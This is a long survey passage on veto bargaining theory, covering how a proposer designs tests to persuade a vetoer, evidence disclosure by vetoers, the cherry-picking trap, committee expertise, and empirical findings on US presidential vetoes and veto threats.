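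- A more risk-averse proposer sets a lower cutoff and makes a lower offer, so vetoes are rarer. With linear loss in the uniform example, he would set the cutoff at 0 and offer 1, which passes half the time. With quadratic loss, he offers 2/3 and succeeds two times in three.
- If higher values of v become relatively more likely throughout the range, he sets a lower cutoff and makes a higher offer, and vetoes are again rarer. It is enough for this that the average of v above every possible cutoff goes up. A general shift of probability towards higher values is not always enough.

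So he reveals less to a vetoer who is likely to agree with him, much as the proposer who offered a menu gave such a vetoer less choice. Kamenica and Gentzkow had already noticed that bringing the two parties' interests closer can reduce the information that passes between them.

In Kim and colleagues' summary of their article, an industry lobbyist always wants less regulation, while the policymaker's best policy depends on how much good the regulation does. The lobbyist needs only an endorsement from an expert with suitable views. If the legislature is sympathetic, he should go to a free-market think tank, which would object only if deregulation were catastrophic. If it is more sceptical, he needs a more centrist think tank, whose approval is harder to get and therefore more convincing. They suggested the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings as respective examples.

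### The order of test and offer

Sometimes the proposer can wait for the result before he decides what to propose, as when an interest group commissions a study and then drafts a bill. Kim and colleagues call this "persuasion first". In other cases the offer has to come first, as when a committee can make the case for hiring someone only after it has chosen a candidate. In general, a proposer who sees the result does at least as well as one who doesn't, because he can fit his offer to it.

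If the vetoer has quadratic loss and the proposer is not risk-loving, the order of the offer and the test does not matter, because his best plan contains only one positive offer. In the uniform example, he can offer 2/3, run the test, and let her veto if the result is bad. Seeing a bad result first would not help him, because he would have nothing to offer that she would accept. The outcome is the same if the test comes first but only she sees the result.

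A menu wouldn't help him either. After a good result, her expected best policy is 1/3. If the menu included both 1/3 and 2/3, she would choose 1/3, and his gain in those cases would fall from 8/9 to 5/9. More generally, when only the vetoer sees the result, she would also accept any policy she picks from a menu as a single offer. A proposer who saw the result could therefore do at least as well without a menu, and the single offer of 2/3 brings him as much as seeing the result would.

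He also doesn't need to promise that his offer is final. He has no reason to follow a veto with a milder offer, because vetoes occur only when v is below −1/3, where no policy is better than the status quo for both sides. She can't gain by holding out after a good result. If he saw the result too, he knows her expected ideal point, and Primo's argument about known preferences applies. If she alone saw it, he takes her veto as a sign that the result was bad. He also wouldn't want a second test after a good result, because he would then face a vetoer whose v is uniform between −1/3 and 1, and the table above shows that he does best to tell her nothing more.

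A proposer who can design the test therefore does not need the commitment that was so valuable in the earlier models, but he must commit to running the test as announced and letting the vetoer see the result.

### A vetoer with linear loss

The neat results depend on quadratic loss. If the vetoer has linear loss, the proposer can no longer use her expected ideal point to predict what she will accept.

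Suppose v is either 0.15 or 0.7, the high value has probability 0.3, and the proposer also has linear loss. If the vetoer accepts an offer p between 0.3 and 0.7, she gains p when v is 0.7 and loses p − 0.3 when v is 0.15. Without further information, she accepts if 0.3p is at least 0.7(p − 0.3), which holds for p up to 0.525. With quadratic loss, her limit would have been twice the mean of v, or 0.63.

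Every type wants some change here, so the proposer should give a quadratic-loss vetoer no information. With linear loss, a test does help the proposer. Let μ be the vetoer's belief that v is 0.7. Each small increase in an offer below 0.7 benefits her with probability μ and hurts her with probability 1 − μ, so her expected loss is 1 − 2μ per unit. This loss falls as μ rises, so the highest offer she will accept rises at an increasing rate, reaching 0.7 when μ is 4/11 (about 0.364). Beyond 0.7, an increase hurts her whatever v is, and her limit rises at a constant rate with μ. The proposer therefore aims for a belief of exactly 4/11.

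He can do this with a test that always gives a good result when v is 0.7 and gives one with probability 0.75 when v is 0.15. The overall probability of a good result is 0.825. A bad result means that v is 0.15, so she accepts at most 0.3.

| Plan | Policy | Proposer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both learn v, then an offer | 1 or 0.3 | 0.510 |
| No information | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Offer of 0.7, then the test | 0.7 or the status quo | 0.578 |
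| The test, then an offer | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.630 |

Now the order matters. If he offers first, he loses the deal after a bad result, whereas testing first lets him fall back on 0.3, which avoids vetoes altogether. That adds 0.175 × 0.3, or about 0.05, to his expected gain.

When the proposer must offer first, the test helps him only if the probability of the high value is intermediate, between 3/14 and 4/11 in this example. Below that range, a good result would be too rare to justify the risk of a veto, so he makes the highest offer that the vetoer accepts without information. Above it, she would accept 0.7 or more even without the test.

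A yes/no test may not be enough with linear loss either. In another of their examples, v is 0, 0.1 or 0.5 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Without information the vetoer accepts nothing. The best test with two results gives the proposer 0.133 on average, while revealing v gives him 0.14. The difference is small, but it means that the case for a simple endorsement depends on the formula for her loss. It is hard to say whether real policymakers are closer to quadratic or to linear loss, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one. In both cases, the proposer gains by controlling what the vetoer learns if there is enough disagreement to begin with.

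### If the proposer already knows the answer

So far, when the proposer chose the test, he knew no more about v than the vetoer did. Suppose instead that he knows v from the start and can only tell her about it.

Talk alone then has no effect. The proposer wants her to accept a high offer whatever v is, so he would always say whatever makes her most willing, and she ignores him because she knows this. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proved more generally that a sender who cares only about getting the listener to do more of something cannot persuade her by talk. By contrast, Matthews's vetoer could convey something by talking because types with different ideal points want different offers.

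The proposer might do better if he had evidence that he could withhold but not falsify. In the uniform example, suppose he plans to prove only that v is at least −1/3 and to offer 2/3. If he knows that v is 0.9, he does better to prove that it is at least 1/2 and get 1. The vetoer will therefore infer from the vaguer proof that v is below 1/2. The average between −1/3 and 1/2 is 1/12, so she would then accept at most 1/6. A proposer who knows that v is 0.3 would rather prove that and get 0.6, which makes the vaguer proof even less persuasive.

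The plan works only if the good result already gives the proposer his ideal point, because then he has nothing to gain by proving more. This happens in the uniform example if he has linear loss and proves only that v is at least 0. With quadratic loss he could also prove only this much, but his expected gain would be 0.5 instead of 0.593.

The proposer can avoid this problem by fixing the offer of 2/3 before he learns v. If v then turns out to be 0.9, he can no longer ask for 1, so he has no reason to prove more than the vetoer needs to know. There is then an equilibrium in which he reveals only whether v is at least −1/3, and he gets 0.593 after all. A proposer who can't bind himself to a test can therefore do better by making the offer early than by waiting for the facts, although testing first usually has the advantage.

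Kamenica and Lin calculated that if both sides' preferences were drawn at random and there were two possible actions, the sender would gain nothing from committing to a test at least a quarter of the time. But the proposer in veto bargaining wants the vetoer to accept whatever the facts are, so commitment helps him whenever she would otherwise refuse. The problem is different when he knows which policies would work and she cannot judge them, as in *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026).

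### Who loses

The best test leaves the vetoer no better off on average than the status quo, because the proposer chooses an offer that leaves her indifferent after a good result, and she keeps the status quo after a bad one. If she had known v in the uniform example, the same offer of 2/3 would have given her an average gain of 4/27, or about 0.148.

The difference comes from the cases in which she accepts by mistake. Half the time that she accepts 2/3, v is below 1/3 and she would have preferred the status quo. In a quarter of all acceptances, v is below 0, so she would have liked to move policy in the other direction. She knows these odds and still accepts because the good cases just make up for the bad ones.

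The vetoer would therefore gain a lot from doing her own private research, which would also halve the proposer's expected gain. Information that both sides see would help her slightly less, because the proposer could fit his offer to it. So a legislature with its own analysts is in a much stronger position than one that relies on studies from lobbyists, even honest ones.

The studies are accurate and the vetoer interprets them correctly, so nobody deceives her. Punishing false statements would change nothing, and neither would requiring the proposer to publish every study he commissions, since he already does. He benefits from choosing which question to study, and he asks whether deregulation would be very harmful but never whether it would be good.

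### How freely a proposer can choose the test

Three assumptions look strong: that any test is possible, that it costs nothing, and that the proposer can't interfere with the result.

The first one matters less than it seems, because the best test is so simple that he needs only one expert whose threshold is in the right place. Jenny Kim found much the same in a different setting in her thesis, *The Role of Information and Inequality on Political Institutions* (2025). A firm doesn't know how safe its new product is and designs a study whose result its regulator will also see. Afterwards either of them can pay to go to court, where the truth comes out. Again the firm's best study has two possible results. If the regulator is inclined to sue from the start, the study reveals only whether the product is extremely unsafe. The firm accepts exposure in the worst cases in order to reassure the regulator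 about all the others. Kim's examples include drug companies that design their own trials and oil companies that select experts to assess spill prevention.

If testing is costly, the proposer may choose not to test when the gain is small. In the uniform example with a lowest v of −1/2, a test that cost him the equivalent of 0.05 would not be worth running. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) showed that the graphical method still works if a study's cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty.

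The third assumption is the most doubtful. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a body such as a central bank issues a report, but with some probability the political leader dictates what it says, and the audience can't tell whether this has happened. To apply this to the uniform example, suppose the offer is 2/3 and the vetoer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the proposer can dictate a good result whatever v is. With the old cutoff of −1/3, she would accept no offer above 0.571 after a good result. If he raises the honest test's cutoff to about −0.211, she accepts 2/3 with probability 0.645, slightly less than before. But if the chance of interference is above one in four, no cutoff will make her accept 2/3, and he has to ask for less.

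The result therefore holds under slight distrust, but how much commitment lobbyists have is disputed. Little compared five explanations of how persuasion can work on rational people: sending the message may be costly, the two sides may share some interests, the listener may be able to check what she hears, the speaker may have a reputation to protect, or he may be able to commit to a way of reporting. He concluded that commitment models, though very popular among theorists, aren't well suited to explaining most of what researchers have found about campaigns, partisan media and lobbying. A lobbyist usually has the facts before deciding what to say about them, so the relevant case is usually the one in which he already knows v.

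The objection is weaker when the proposer doesn't know the answer, has to hire an outside body to find out, and can't prevent publication. A government that refers a question to an independent commission is probably in this position. It then sets the cutoff, in effect, by choosing the commissioners.

The model also assumes that the vetoer knows how likely the test is to give each result in each case. That is plausible for a committee chair with experienced staff, but much less so for the voters of a school district. Kamenica, Kim and Zapechelnyuk (2021), in an editorial on the field, thought it implausible that individual voters or consumers would share a common prior and process new information as the standard theory requires. A voter who trusted any favourable report would be easier to exploit than the model's vetoer, and one who distrusted every report from the school board could not be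 persuaded.

Field evidence could narrow down some of this, but *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes such evidence as quite sparse. It proposes a test of whether observed choices could have come from a sender of this kind, without assuming what the sender wants.

### Vetoers who know their own preferences

At the end of their article, Kim and colleagues announced parallel work on vetoers whose preferences are known only to themselves, which would connect persuasion with most of the rest of the theory. That work doesn't seem to have appeared. The CV that Jenny Kim (2024) published in December lists five working papers, all on other subjects, and the 2025 thesis has no chapter on it. RePEc's page on the third author, *Richard Van Weelden*, doesn't list it either.

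The problem is different if the vetoer already knows v, because a study of v then tells her nothing. It can still inform the proposer, as an opinion poll does before a school budget vote. In the uniform example, a poll that told him v exactly would help him and leave the vetoer worse off on average, so she might prefer not to answer, or to answer misleadingly. If she knows her values but not what the policy would do, the proposer could still persuade her about its effects, but he wouldn't know what news would be enough. The nearest published work is probably *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), in which a vetoer who knows her ideal point chooses what evidence of it to show the proposer.

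## When one side already knows the facts: disclosure and distrust (2024 to 2026)

A vetoer can threaten to reject a proposal whether or not she would, so the threat alone doesn't prove what she will do. Some vetoers can also offer evidence of their preferences. A union that has to approve a pay deal might show the employer a survey of its members, and a legislator might share private polling from her district. In *From Design to Disclosure*, S. Nageeb Ali, Andreas Kleiner and Kun Zhang study what a vetoer who knows her ideal point can gain from such evidence.

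### Proving part of the truth

Before the proposer makes his single offer, the vetoer sends a message that names a set of ideal points, and the set must contain her own. If her ideal point v is 0.2, she can prove that v is exactly 0.2, that it is at most 0.3, or that it is either 0.2 or 0.45, but not that it is at most 0.1. She can also name every possible value, which amounts to silence. Neither side can commit, so she sends whatever message helps her most, and he makes his best offer given what he infers from it.

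In their model the vetoer always wants some change and the proposer always wants more. If the proposer's ideal point is 1, the vetoer's ideal point v lies between 0 and 1/2. She gains nothing by proving exactly what v is, because the proposer then offers 2v, which is no better for her than the status quo.

This is the reverse of the disclosure models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981, in which the seller with the best goods gains by proving their quality. Buyers then think less of everyone who stays silent, so the next-best seller proves his quality too, and so on until buyers know every seller's quality. The vetoer has no such reason to disclose first.

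Suppose v is uniform between 0 and 1/2 and both parties have linear loss. Without evidence, an offer a passes with probability 1 − a, so the proposer offers 1/2, and every type below 1/4 vetoes it. With evidence, there is an equilibrium in which the types sort themselves into groups:

- Types between 1/4 and 1/2 prove only that v is in that range, and he offers 1/2.
- Types between 1/8 and 1/4 prove only that, and he offers 1/4.
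- The ranges and the offers go on halving in the same way towards 0.

Everyone in the first group accepts 1/2. A higher offer a would pass with probability 2(1 − a), so the expected gain is 2a(1 − a), which falls as a rises above 1/2. The other groups are smaller copies of the first. A vetoer at 0.2, who would have vetoed 1/2, now accepts 1/4 and gains 0.15.

A vetoer at 0.15 is in the same group and would prefer the offer of 1/8 that the next group gets, but she cannot send that group's message because it would be false. If she sends an unexpected true message, the proposer assumes she has the highest ideal point consistent with it and offers twice that, so she gains nothing.

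| What the vetoer proves | Proposer's expected gain | Vetoer's average gain | Chance of a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Which of the halving groups she is in | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Her exact ideal point | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows are equilibria because the same sceptical inference deters any departure. The grouping comes from *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019), which studies a buyer facing a monopolist. In this example, 2v corresponds to the buyer's valuation.

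They also found that the buyer gains nothing if she must either reveal everything or stay silent, and the same argument applies to the vetoer. Suppose silence led to an offer of 0.4. Every type above 0.2 would then stay silent, and the proposer would do better by offering that whole group 1/2. To gain from disclosure, the vetoer therefore needs to be able to prove part of the truth without revealing all of it.

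### As good as an outside designer

Voluntary disclosure can be compared with disclosure by an outside designer who knows v and commits in advance to a rule for what to tell the proposer. Such a designer can achieve any outcome that voluntary disclosure can. Conversely, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang proved that if v has a density, the disclosure game has equilibria with average payoffs arbitrarily close to any pair the designer can achieve.

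The proof has two steps. If the designer's rule sorts types into a finite number of separate groups, the vetoer can prove which group she belongs to, and the proposer's scepticism deters her from sending any other message, as in the example. But a designer may also treat the same type differently at random, whereas a vetoer who chooses her own message will randomize only if she is indifferent.

An example with two types shows the difficulty. Suppose v is 0.2 or 0.4 and the high type has probability 0.6. With linear loss the proposer offers 0.8, and no vetoer gains. A designer could put all the low types and two thirds of the high types into one group. The two types would then be equally likely within the group, and the proposer would be just willing to offer 0.4, the high type's favourite policy. The vetoer's average gain would be 0.16. Voluntary disclosure cannot achieve this because every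 high type would join the group. The high type would again have probability 0.6, and the proposer would go back to offering 0.8.

Now suppose the two types are spread over narrow bands around 0.2 and 0.4. The upper band is cut into thin slices, and two in every three slices belong to the group. A vetoer in one of the other slices would like to join, but she can't truthfully name a set that leaves her out. If the slices are thin enough, the group looks almost the same to the proposer as the designer's.

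This is clever, but it is the least realistic part of the result. Few people can prove that their ideal point lies in one of four hundred thin slices, and they would probably need a trusted intermediary to certify it. Simple ranges, like the halving groups, are more plausible.

The theorem also does not determine a single outcome. Evidence can raise the vetoer's average gain from 0.125 to 0.167 or cut it to zero, depending on which messages the proposer expects. The theorem shows that two sets of outcomes are equal but does not identify the outcomes in them, because nobody had yet worked out everything a designer could achieve in veto bargaining.

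In the pricing version, if buyers have a tiny preference for telling the whole truth, every equilibrium in which some buyers fail to trade disappears, because such a buyer would rather prove her valuation and trade at a price equal to it. The same reasoning should remove avoidable vetoes in bargaining, though it doesn't settle who gets the gains from agreement.

### Vetoers who gain from full proof

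A vetoer with v above 1/2 can prove it and get an offer of 1, which she prefers to the status quo. Any equilibrium must therefore give her at least her payoff from 1. In the uniform example, complete silence is no longer an equilibrium, because types above 5/6 would prove their position to get 1 instead of 2/3.

But one equilibrium improves on the single offer for both sides. Types above 5/6 prove that and get 1. Types between 1/3 and 5/6 prove that and get 2/3, as they would have anyway. Types between 1/6 and 1/3 get 1/3, and the ranges below that halve as before. Only types below 0 keep the status quo. Compared with a single offer, the proposer's expected gain rises from 0.296 to 0.369 and the vetoer's average gain rises from 0.148 to 0.158, with no type doing worse.

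His 0.369 is even more than the 0.333 he gets from the best menu. Evidence loosens the incentive condition that limits a menu, because a vetoer at 0.6 cannot pass for one at 0.3.

### An expert committee and a floor that cannot amend

The proposer is often better informed than the vetoer. She may know exactly what she wants but not what his proposal would do, so she has to consider why he chose it.

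Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, studied this problem in the United States House of Representatives. The House sets its own rules, yet it often agrees to vote on a committee's bill without amending it. They argued that a majority gives up the power to amend because a committee has little reason to become expert, or to use its expertise openly, if the floor can rewrite its proposals.

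In their model an outcome depends on the policy and on an unknown number, which the committee can learn at a cost. Suppose the floor would like an outcome of 0 and the committee an outcome of 0.1, both with quadratic loss. If the law stays as it is, the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. When the floor cannot amend, the committee is the proposer and the floor is the vetoer. An expert committee then behaves as follows:

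- If the present law would lead to an outcome above 0.1 or below −0.3, the committee proposes a bill that brings the outcome to 0.1. The floor passes it, because the status quo is worse.
- If the outcome would be between −0.3 and −0.1, the committee proposes a fixed increase of 0.4. The floor can only tell that the outcome lies somewhere in this range. It is indifferent on average, and passes the bill.
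- If the outcome would be between −0.1 and 0.1, the committee's bill is a modest increase, and the floor rejects it.

The floor rejects some bills that would benefit both sides. Both would prefer 0 to an outcome of −0.05, but at 0.05 only the committee would want an increase. The floor cannot tell these cases apart, so the present law survives in a fifth of all cases, and in half of those both sides would have gained from a change.

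The floor still benefits from the rule. Under Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas, its average loss in this example is 0.015. If it could amend, it would use anything it learned to pull the outcome back to 0, so the committee would reveal much less, and the floor's loss would be 0.031. If the committee were uninformed, the floor's loss would be 0.083. The floor therefore gives up the right to amend if the committee's ideal outcome is within about 0.16 of its own, whatever the cost of expertise. It keeps that right if the gap is more than about 0.2, and in between the choice depends on the cost.

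### A proposer with many policies to choose from

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the floor knows what the bill says but is unsure of its effects. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, by Ali, Maximilian Mihm and Lucas Siga, the vetoer, called the responder, also doesn't know which policies were feasible and may be unable to judge the one proposed.

Only the proposer sees the "basket", a finite set of feasible policies and what each is worth to both sides. He proposes one of these policies. With probability λ the vetoer can evaluate it, and she approves it if it makes her better off. If she can't evaluate it, she learns only that he has proposed something, and still has to approve or reject it. He doesn't know whether she can evaluate it.

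In the main example, a policy is a number x, worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the vetoer. Each x is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so a random policy is worth 1 to each side on average. It benefits both with probability 0.86, so the two sides seem to have little to disagree about.

Suppose first that she can never evaluate anything. He then proposes the policy with the largest x in the basket. With K policies, the largest x averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 1.83 for three policies and 2.08 for four. She breaks even at 2, so she approves his proposal when there are up to three policies and rejects it when there are four or more, even though more options ought to make a good deal easier to find.

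Now let there be eight policies, and let λ be 1/4.

1. If she always approved blindly, a proposal that benefits both would pass for certain, and a harmful one would pass three times in four. Suppose his best policy overall is worth 3 to him, and his best mutually beneficial one is worth 1.9. He would expect 2.25 from the first, so he would propose it. Across all baskets he would do this often enough to make blind approval a bad bet.
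2. If she always rejected blindly, a harmful proposal could never pass. He would propose a mutually beneficial policy whenever he had one, and then she ought to approve.
3. So she must approve blindly some of the time, and the probability must make him just restrained enough to leave her indifferent. It comes to about 0.17.

At that rate he "cherry-picks" a harmful policy only if it is worth about three times as much to him as his best mutually beneficial one. His offers benefit both sides in about 84 per cent of baskets, but overall approval is only about 34 per cent. About 21 percentage points of that come from informed vetoers, who like most of what they see, and about 13 from blind approval.

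Her caution is rational because, even among the good policies, he picks those closest to her break-even point, so a good offer helps her little. Since she is indifferent, the average harmful offer must hurt her about five times as much as the average good one helps her.

| Eight policies, λ = 1/4 | Proposer's payoff | Vetoer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| He commits to mutually beneficial offers | 1.47 | 0.53 |
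| Chance picks the policy from the basket | 0.90 | 1.03 |

In the last row, he would earn about 55 per cent more by letting chance choose for him, because she would then have no reason to suspect the choice and would always approve it blindly.

Ali, Mihm and Siga showed that the equilibrium is essentially unique, so the two sides cannot reach a better outcome by changing what they expect of each other. Such expectations do affect the outcome in disclosure and leapfrogging.

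### Larger baskets, and a vetoer with known preferences

As the basket grows, the proposer makes mutually beneficial offers with a probability approaching 1, but approval in the example falls towards 25 per cent, which means she approves almost nothing blindly. With many policies to choose from, he can find one that leaves her with almost no gain, so even a tiny risk of a harmful offer is enough to deter her.

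The damage depends on how much he could gain by cheating. Let t be his proportional gain from getting his favourite policy instead of his best mutually beneficial one. In large baskets of known size, the probability of blind approval approaches the smaller of 1 and λ/((1 − λ)t). In the exponential example, his payoff has no upper limit, so t is infinite.

The limit is milder in the 1978 model. Suppose both sides know that the vetoer has v = 0.3. With quadratic loss, the proposer gains 0.84 from a policy of 0.6 and 1 from his ideal point, so t is about 0.19. Suppose also that a policy drawn at random would benefit her on average, and that she can evaluate his proposal with probability 0.1. When there are very many feasible policies, he nearly always proposes something just under 0.6, as Romer and Rosenthal's proposer would. When she can't evaluate the proposal, she approves it only about 58%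 of the time, so it fails about three times in eight even though he knows her preferences.

In this limit, the vetoer would always approve blindly if she could evaluate proposals with a probability above 0.16. The threshold would be 0.4 with linear loss, where the proposer cares more about the last part of the way to 1. More generally, she rejects more often if he is less risk-averse or she is more risk-averse.

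Ali, Mihm and Siga illustrate their idea with the American Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles and the British Parliament's three rejections of Theresa May's Brexit deal. In both cases, some opponents asked why the other side had chosen these particular terms. This shows that such suspicion exists, but not that it decided the votes, since many opponents also disliked the terms themselves.

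### What restores trust

A better-informed vetoer helps both sides, up to a point. While she still rejects some proposals blindly, better information doesn't change the proposer's offers, because her blind approval rate adjusts to keep him exactly as restrained as before. But more proposals pass. In the example, raising λ from 1/4 to 1/2 would double both payoffs and raise the approval rate to about 68 per cent.

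Once scrutiny reaches about two thirds, she approves every blind proposal. More scrutiny beyond that still helps her but hurts him, because it only exposes his harmful offers. Lobbyists who spend money educating a regulator may therefore be acting in their own interest, even if the regulator becomes better at catching them. Oversight can also make a proposer work harder to find policies, since more of what he finds will pass. His effort peaks at the same level of scrutiny.

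If the vetoer could commit to a policy, she would approve blindly slightly less often than she does in equilibrium. She would lose nothing at first, because her average gain from blind approval is zero, and the change would make the proposer more restrained when she is informed.

Menus are less reliable. Here a menu weakens the proposer's control over which policy is chosen, whereas when only the vetoer knows her ideal point, it sorts vetoers by their preferences. If she can never evaluate anything and he must offer two policies, she picks one at random, and she approves for baskets of up to six instead of three. But with λ at 1/4 and eight policies, a menu of two makes her reject every blind choice, and approval falls from about a third to about a quarter. With one proposal he had to choose between appealing to an informed vetoer and exploiting an uninformed one, but a menu of two lets him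 do both by pairing a policy she would like with one she would not.

A menu therefore has to be broad compared with the basket. In the example, the top share b of all policies, ranked by his payoff, gives him 1 + ln(1/b) on average. That equals 2, her break-even point, when b is 1/e, or about 37 per cent. By this rule of thumb, three candidates from a field of eight would be just about enough, but three from a hundred would be useless to a board that can't tell them apart. A board that can sometimes tell them apart may still prefer the three, because it can pick out the good one.

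When the proposer searches for policies over time and stops when he likes one, finding them faster can also hurt both sides. In one example with λ at 1/4, a proposer who finds policies twice as fast ends up with 44 per cent less, and the vetoer with 35 per cent less. The faster he finds policies, the longer he can wait for one that suits only him, so she trusts him less.

### What the trap depends on

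Several conditions must hold together. The proposer must not know whether the vetoer can judge his offer. If he knew, he would make good offers to an informed vetoer and harmful ones to an uninformed vetoer, who would reject them all. His favourite policies must harm her, or she would have nothing to fear. For the result about large baskets, his favourites among the good policies must also leave her with almost nothing, because she would trust a proposer who liked policies that were generous to her.

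The assumption that a random policy benefits her on average ensures that any rejection comes from his power to choose. Without it, she might reject simply because most change is bad for her.

The model also allows only one proposal and gives him no past record. A proposer who expects to return every year may hold back to protect his reputation, which could make the trap much less severe.

The proposer also cannot prove anything to the vetoer. If he could prove that a policy makes her better off, he would do so whenever he had such a policy, and she could safely reject any offer that came without proof. But the proof has to be easier to check than the policy itself, or a vetoer who cannot judge the policy cannot judge the proof either. An audit by someone she trusts might qualify, but another long report from the proposer's own staff would not.

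## What veto records and laboratory experiments show

In the theory, vetoes occur mainly because the proposer lacks information about the vetoer. Public records contain neither the vetoer's ideal point nor the proposer's beliefs about it, so researchers infer both from votes, threats and the text of bills. Most have studied American presidents, whose dealings with Congress leave extensive written records. In a laboratory, researchers can assign the preferences themselves.

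### How often presidents veto

*Veto Power and Legislation* (McCarty and Poole, 1995) reports that from 1789 to 1992, presidents vetoed 1,448 bills and returned them to Congress, which overrode 104 of those vetoes. Presidents killed another 1,067 bills by "pocket veto", leaving them unsigned after Congress had adjourned, when no override is possible.

These totals are misleading because most of the bills were trivial. Grover Cleveland vetoed 304 bills in his first term, and most of them would have given veterans' benefits to individuals who did not qualify. Cameron therefore used press coverage to sort bills by importance. He counted 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, about 2 per cent of the bills Congress passed. For very important bills under divided government, when the president's party did not control Congress, the rate was as high as 20 per cent. Both patterns fit the theory, which predicts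 more vetoes when the two sides are further apart and when a vetoed bill is likely to come back.

The number of vetoes in each Congress fits the theory less well. Leaving out pocket vetoes and bills for private individuals, Cameron found an average of about 3.5 vetoes per two-year Congress since 1950 under unified government, and just over 12 under divided government. The theory attributes this difference to the ideological distance between the president and Congress, but Cameron reported that statistical models based on that distance explain the number of vetoes very poorly. The opposition's share of House seats explains it much better. When the opposition holds 50 per cent of the seats, the expected number is about 7.5, and each further percentage point adds about one veto. Seat share has no separate effect in the bargaining models, and Cameron called the result something of a puzzle. The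 test is weak, though, because it compares only 32 Congresses.

Congress tried to override about half of the regular vetoes in the post-war period, and succeeded in about 45 per cent of its attempts. If everyone had known how the pivotal legislator would vote, Congress would have had no reason to make the failed attempts, except to impress an audience. Martin (2017), in *Testing Theories of Congressional—Presidential Interaction with Veto Override Rates*, used override rates to test two models of vetoes and found both inadequate. Cameron (2017), in *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions*, replied that the tests were flawed.

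### Whether the veto power changes bills

The 1978 model is about the content of bills, which is much harder to measure than the number of vetoes. McCarty and Poole tried to measure it for 5,090 proposals that won a recorded vote in Congress between 1961 and 1986. They placed each proposal, its sponsor and the status quo on a single liberal-conservative line, using estimates from congressional voting records. To place the presidents on the same line, they treated the 4,541 positions presidents took on particular votes as votes. The resulting estimates correctly predict 92 per cent of President Kennedy's positions but only 68 per cent of President Ford's.

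In the model, if the sponsor is closer to the president than the status quo is, he can propose his own ideal point, and the status quo should not affect the proposal. Otherwise the veto power constrains him, and the bill should end up exactly as far from the president as the status quo is.

At first, the results seemed roughly consistent with the model. In the constrained group of 778 proposals, a status quo one unit further from the president was associated with a bill 1.44 units further away, while the model predicts 1. The sponsor's position had no clear effect. In the other group, the status quo had a much smaller effect (0.37) and the sponsor's position had a large one.

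That test relies on the model's division of proposals into groups. When McCarty and Poole let the data determine which proposals were constrained, only 156 clearly were, and the sponsor's position mattered in both groups. They concluded that presidents have less influence over bills than the model predicts. They thought hidden preferences probably blurred the boundary between the groups, since a proposer who is unsure of the president's views weighs his own wishes against the risk of a veto.

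The measurements may be part of the trouble, because the estimated positions of bills are probably too extreme. The average squared distance from the president was 0.19 for sponsors but 0.93 for their bills, although most of these sponsors should have been free to propose what they liked best. In the constrained group, a typical bill was even further from the president than the status quo was, so he should have vetoed it.

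Another difficulty is that, in the theory, some presidents pretend to want less change than they do, so an ideal point estimated from their public statements would include the pretence. McCarty and Poole answered that Congress responds to those public positions anyway. That is reasonable for predicting bills, but it means their data cannot show whether a president was bluffing.

### Concessions after a veto

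Cameron found a way to compare two versions of a bill without knowing exactly where either lies. In a recorded vote, the indifferent member's ideal point is halfway between the bill and the status quo. Suppose the status quo is at 0 and the line between yeas and nays falls at 0.4, so the bill is at 0.8. If the president vetoes it and the line falls at 0.3 on the next version, the new bill is at 0.6. Because the status quo is the same in both votes, the bill moves in the same direction as the line.

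Cameron found that repassed bills commonly moved towards the president, apparently by a substantial amount. Wikisum's *Cameron*, an unsigned set of student notes on his book, puts the share of repassed bills with some concession at 80 per cent, though the site's owner does not vouch for the notes. Cameron and McCarty report that his tests of the deadline prediction also supported the two-round model.

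This is good evidence that vetoes win concessions on the bills that come back, but those bills are a selected group. Congress seldom repasses a minor bill, and it has little reason to repass a major one if it is unwilling to compromise. So the 80 per cent figure, even if accurate, doesn't mean that a president who vetoes a bill can expect a better one four times in five.

The evidence for the honeymoon, in which Congress is more accommodating early in a president's term, is weaker. As McCarty's model predicts, his score of how often Congress votes the way the president wants fell over time under divided government but not under unified government. McCarty and Poole found the effect only among constrained proposals. In that group, the squared distance between bill and president grew by about 0.005 a month, or about a quarter of the average distance over four years. Declining popularity does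 not seem to be the reason, because bills in the group were less favourable to presidents with high approval ratings.

### Veto threats

Cameron and colleagues tested Matthews's model of threats as cheap talk against the rival model in which a broken threat carries a penalty. They started with 2,284 bills, leaving out minor ones and those that Congress had repassed after a veto. From these they took all 162 that presidents vetoed between 1945 and 1992 and a sample of 281 that presidents signed. At least two people read each bill's history to decide whether the president had threatened a veto and whether Congress had changed the bill in response.

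| | Signed | Vetoed, veto stood | Vetoed, Congress overrode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 244 | 79 | 14 |
| Threat, bill unchanged | 0 | 27 | 6 |
| Threat, some concession | 27 | 29 | 7 |
| Threat, all objections met | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The table contains far more vetoes than a random sample would. If one corrects for this using the percentages Cameron and colleagues report, presidents threatened to veto about one bill in seven, and Congress changed about nine in ten of those. Presidents vetoed roughly a fifth of the threatened bills and a twentieth of the others.

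The penalty model fits the data poorly. It predicts that a president will never sign a bill he has threatened to veto unless Congress meets all his objections, yet presidents signed 27 threatened bills that did not meet all their objections, about half of all threatened bills in the sample. Cameron and colleagues concluded that most threats are not binding commitments, although there are famous exceptions, such as the first President Bush's promise to veto new taxes.

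Cameron and colleagues judged that Matthews's model does better, because threats usually bring concessions. Most of the 33 threats that brought none came shortly before an override that succeeded or narrowly failed, when Congress had less need of the president's consent. In the model's informative equilibrium, every veto follows a threat and a concession, but only 36 of the 162 vetoes did. More than half came without any threat. Cameron and colleagues counted these as compatible with the model because it always has a second equilibrium, in which talk conveys nothing, but this also makes the model hard to refute. The model fits landmark bills better, since 18 of the 26 vetoes of such bills followed a threat.

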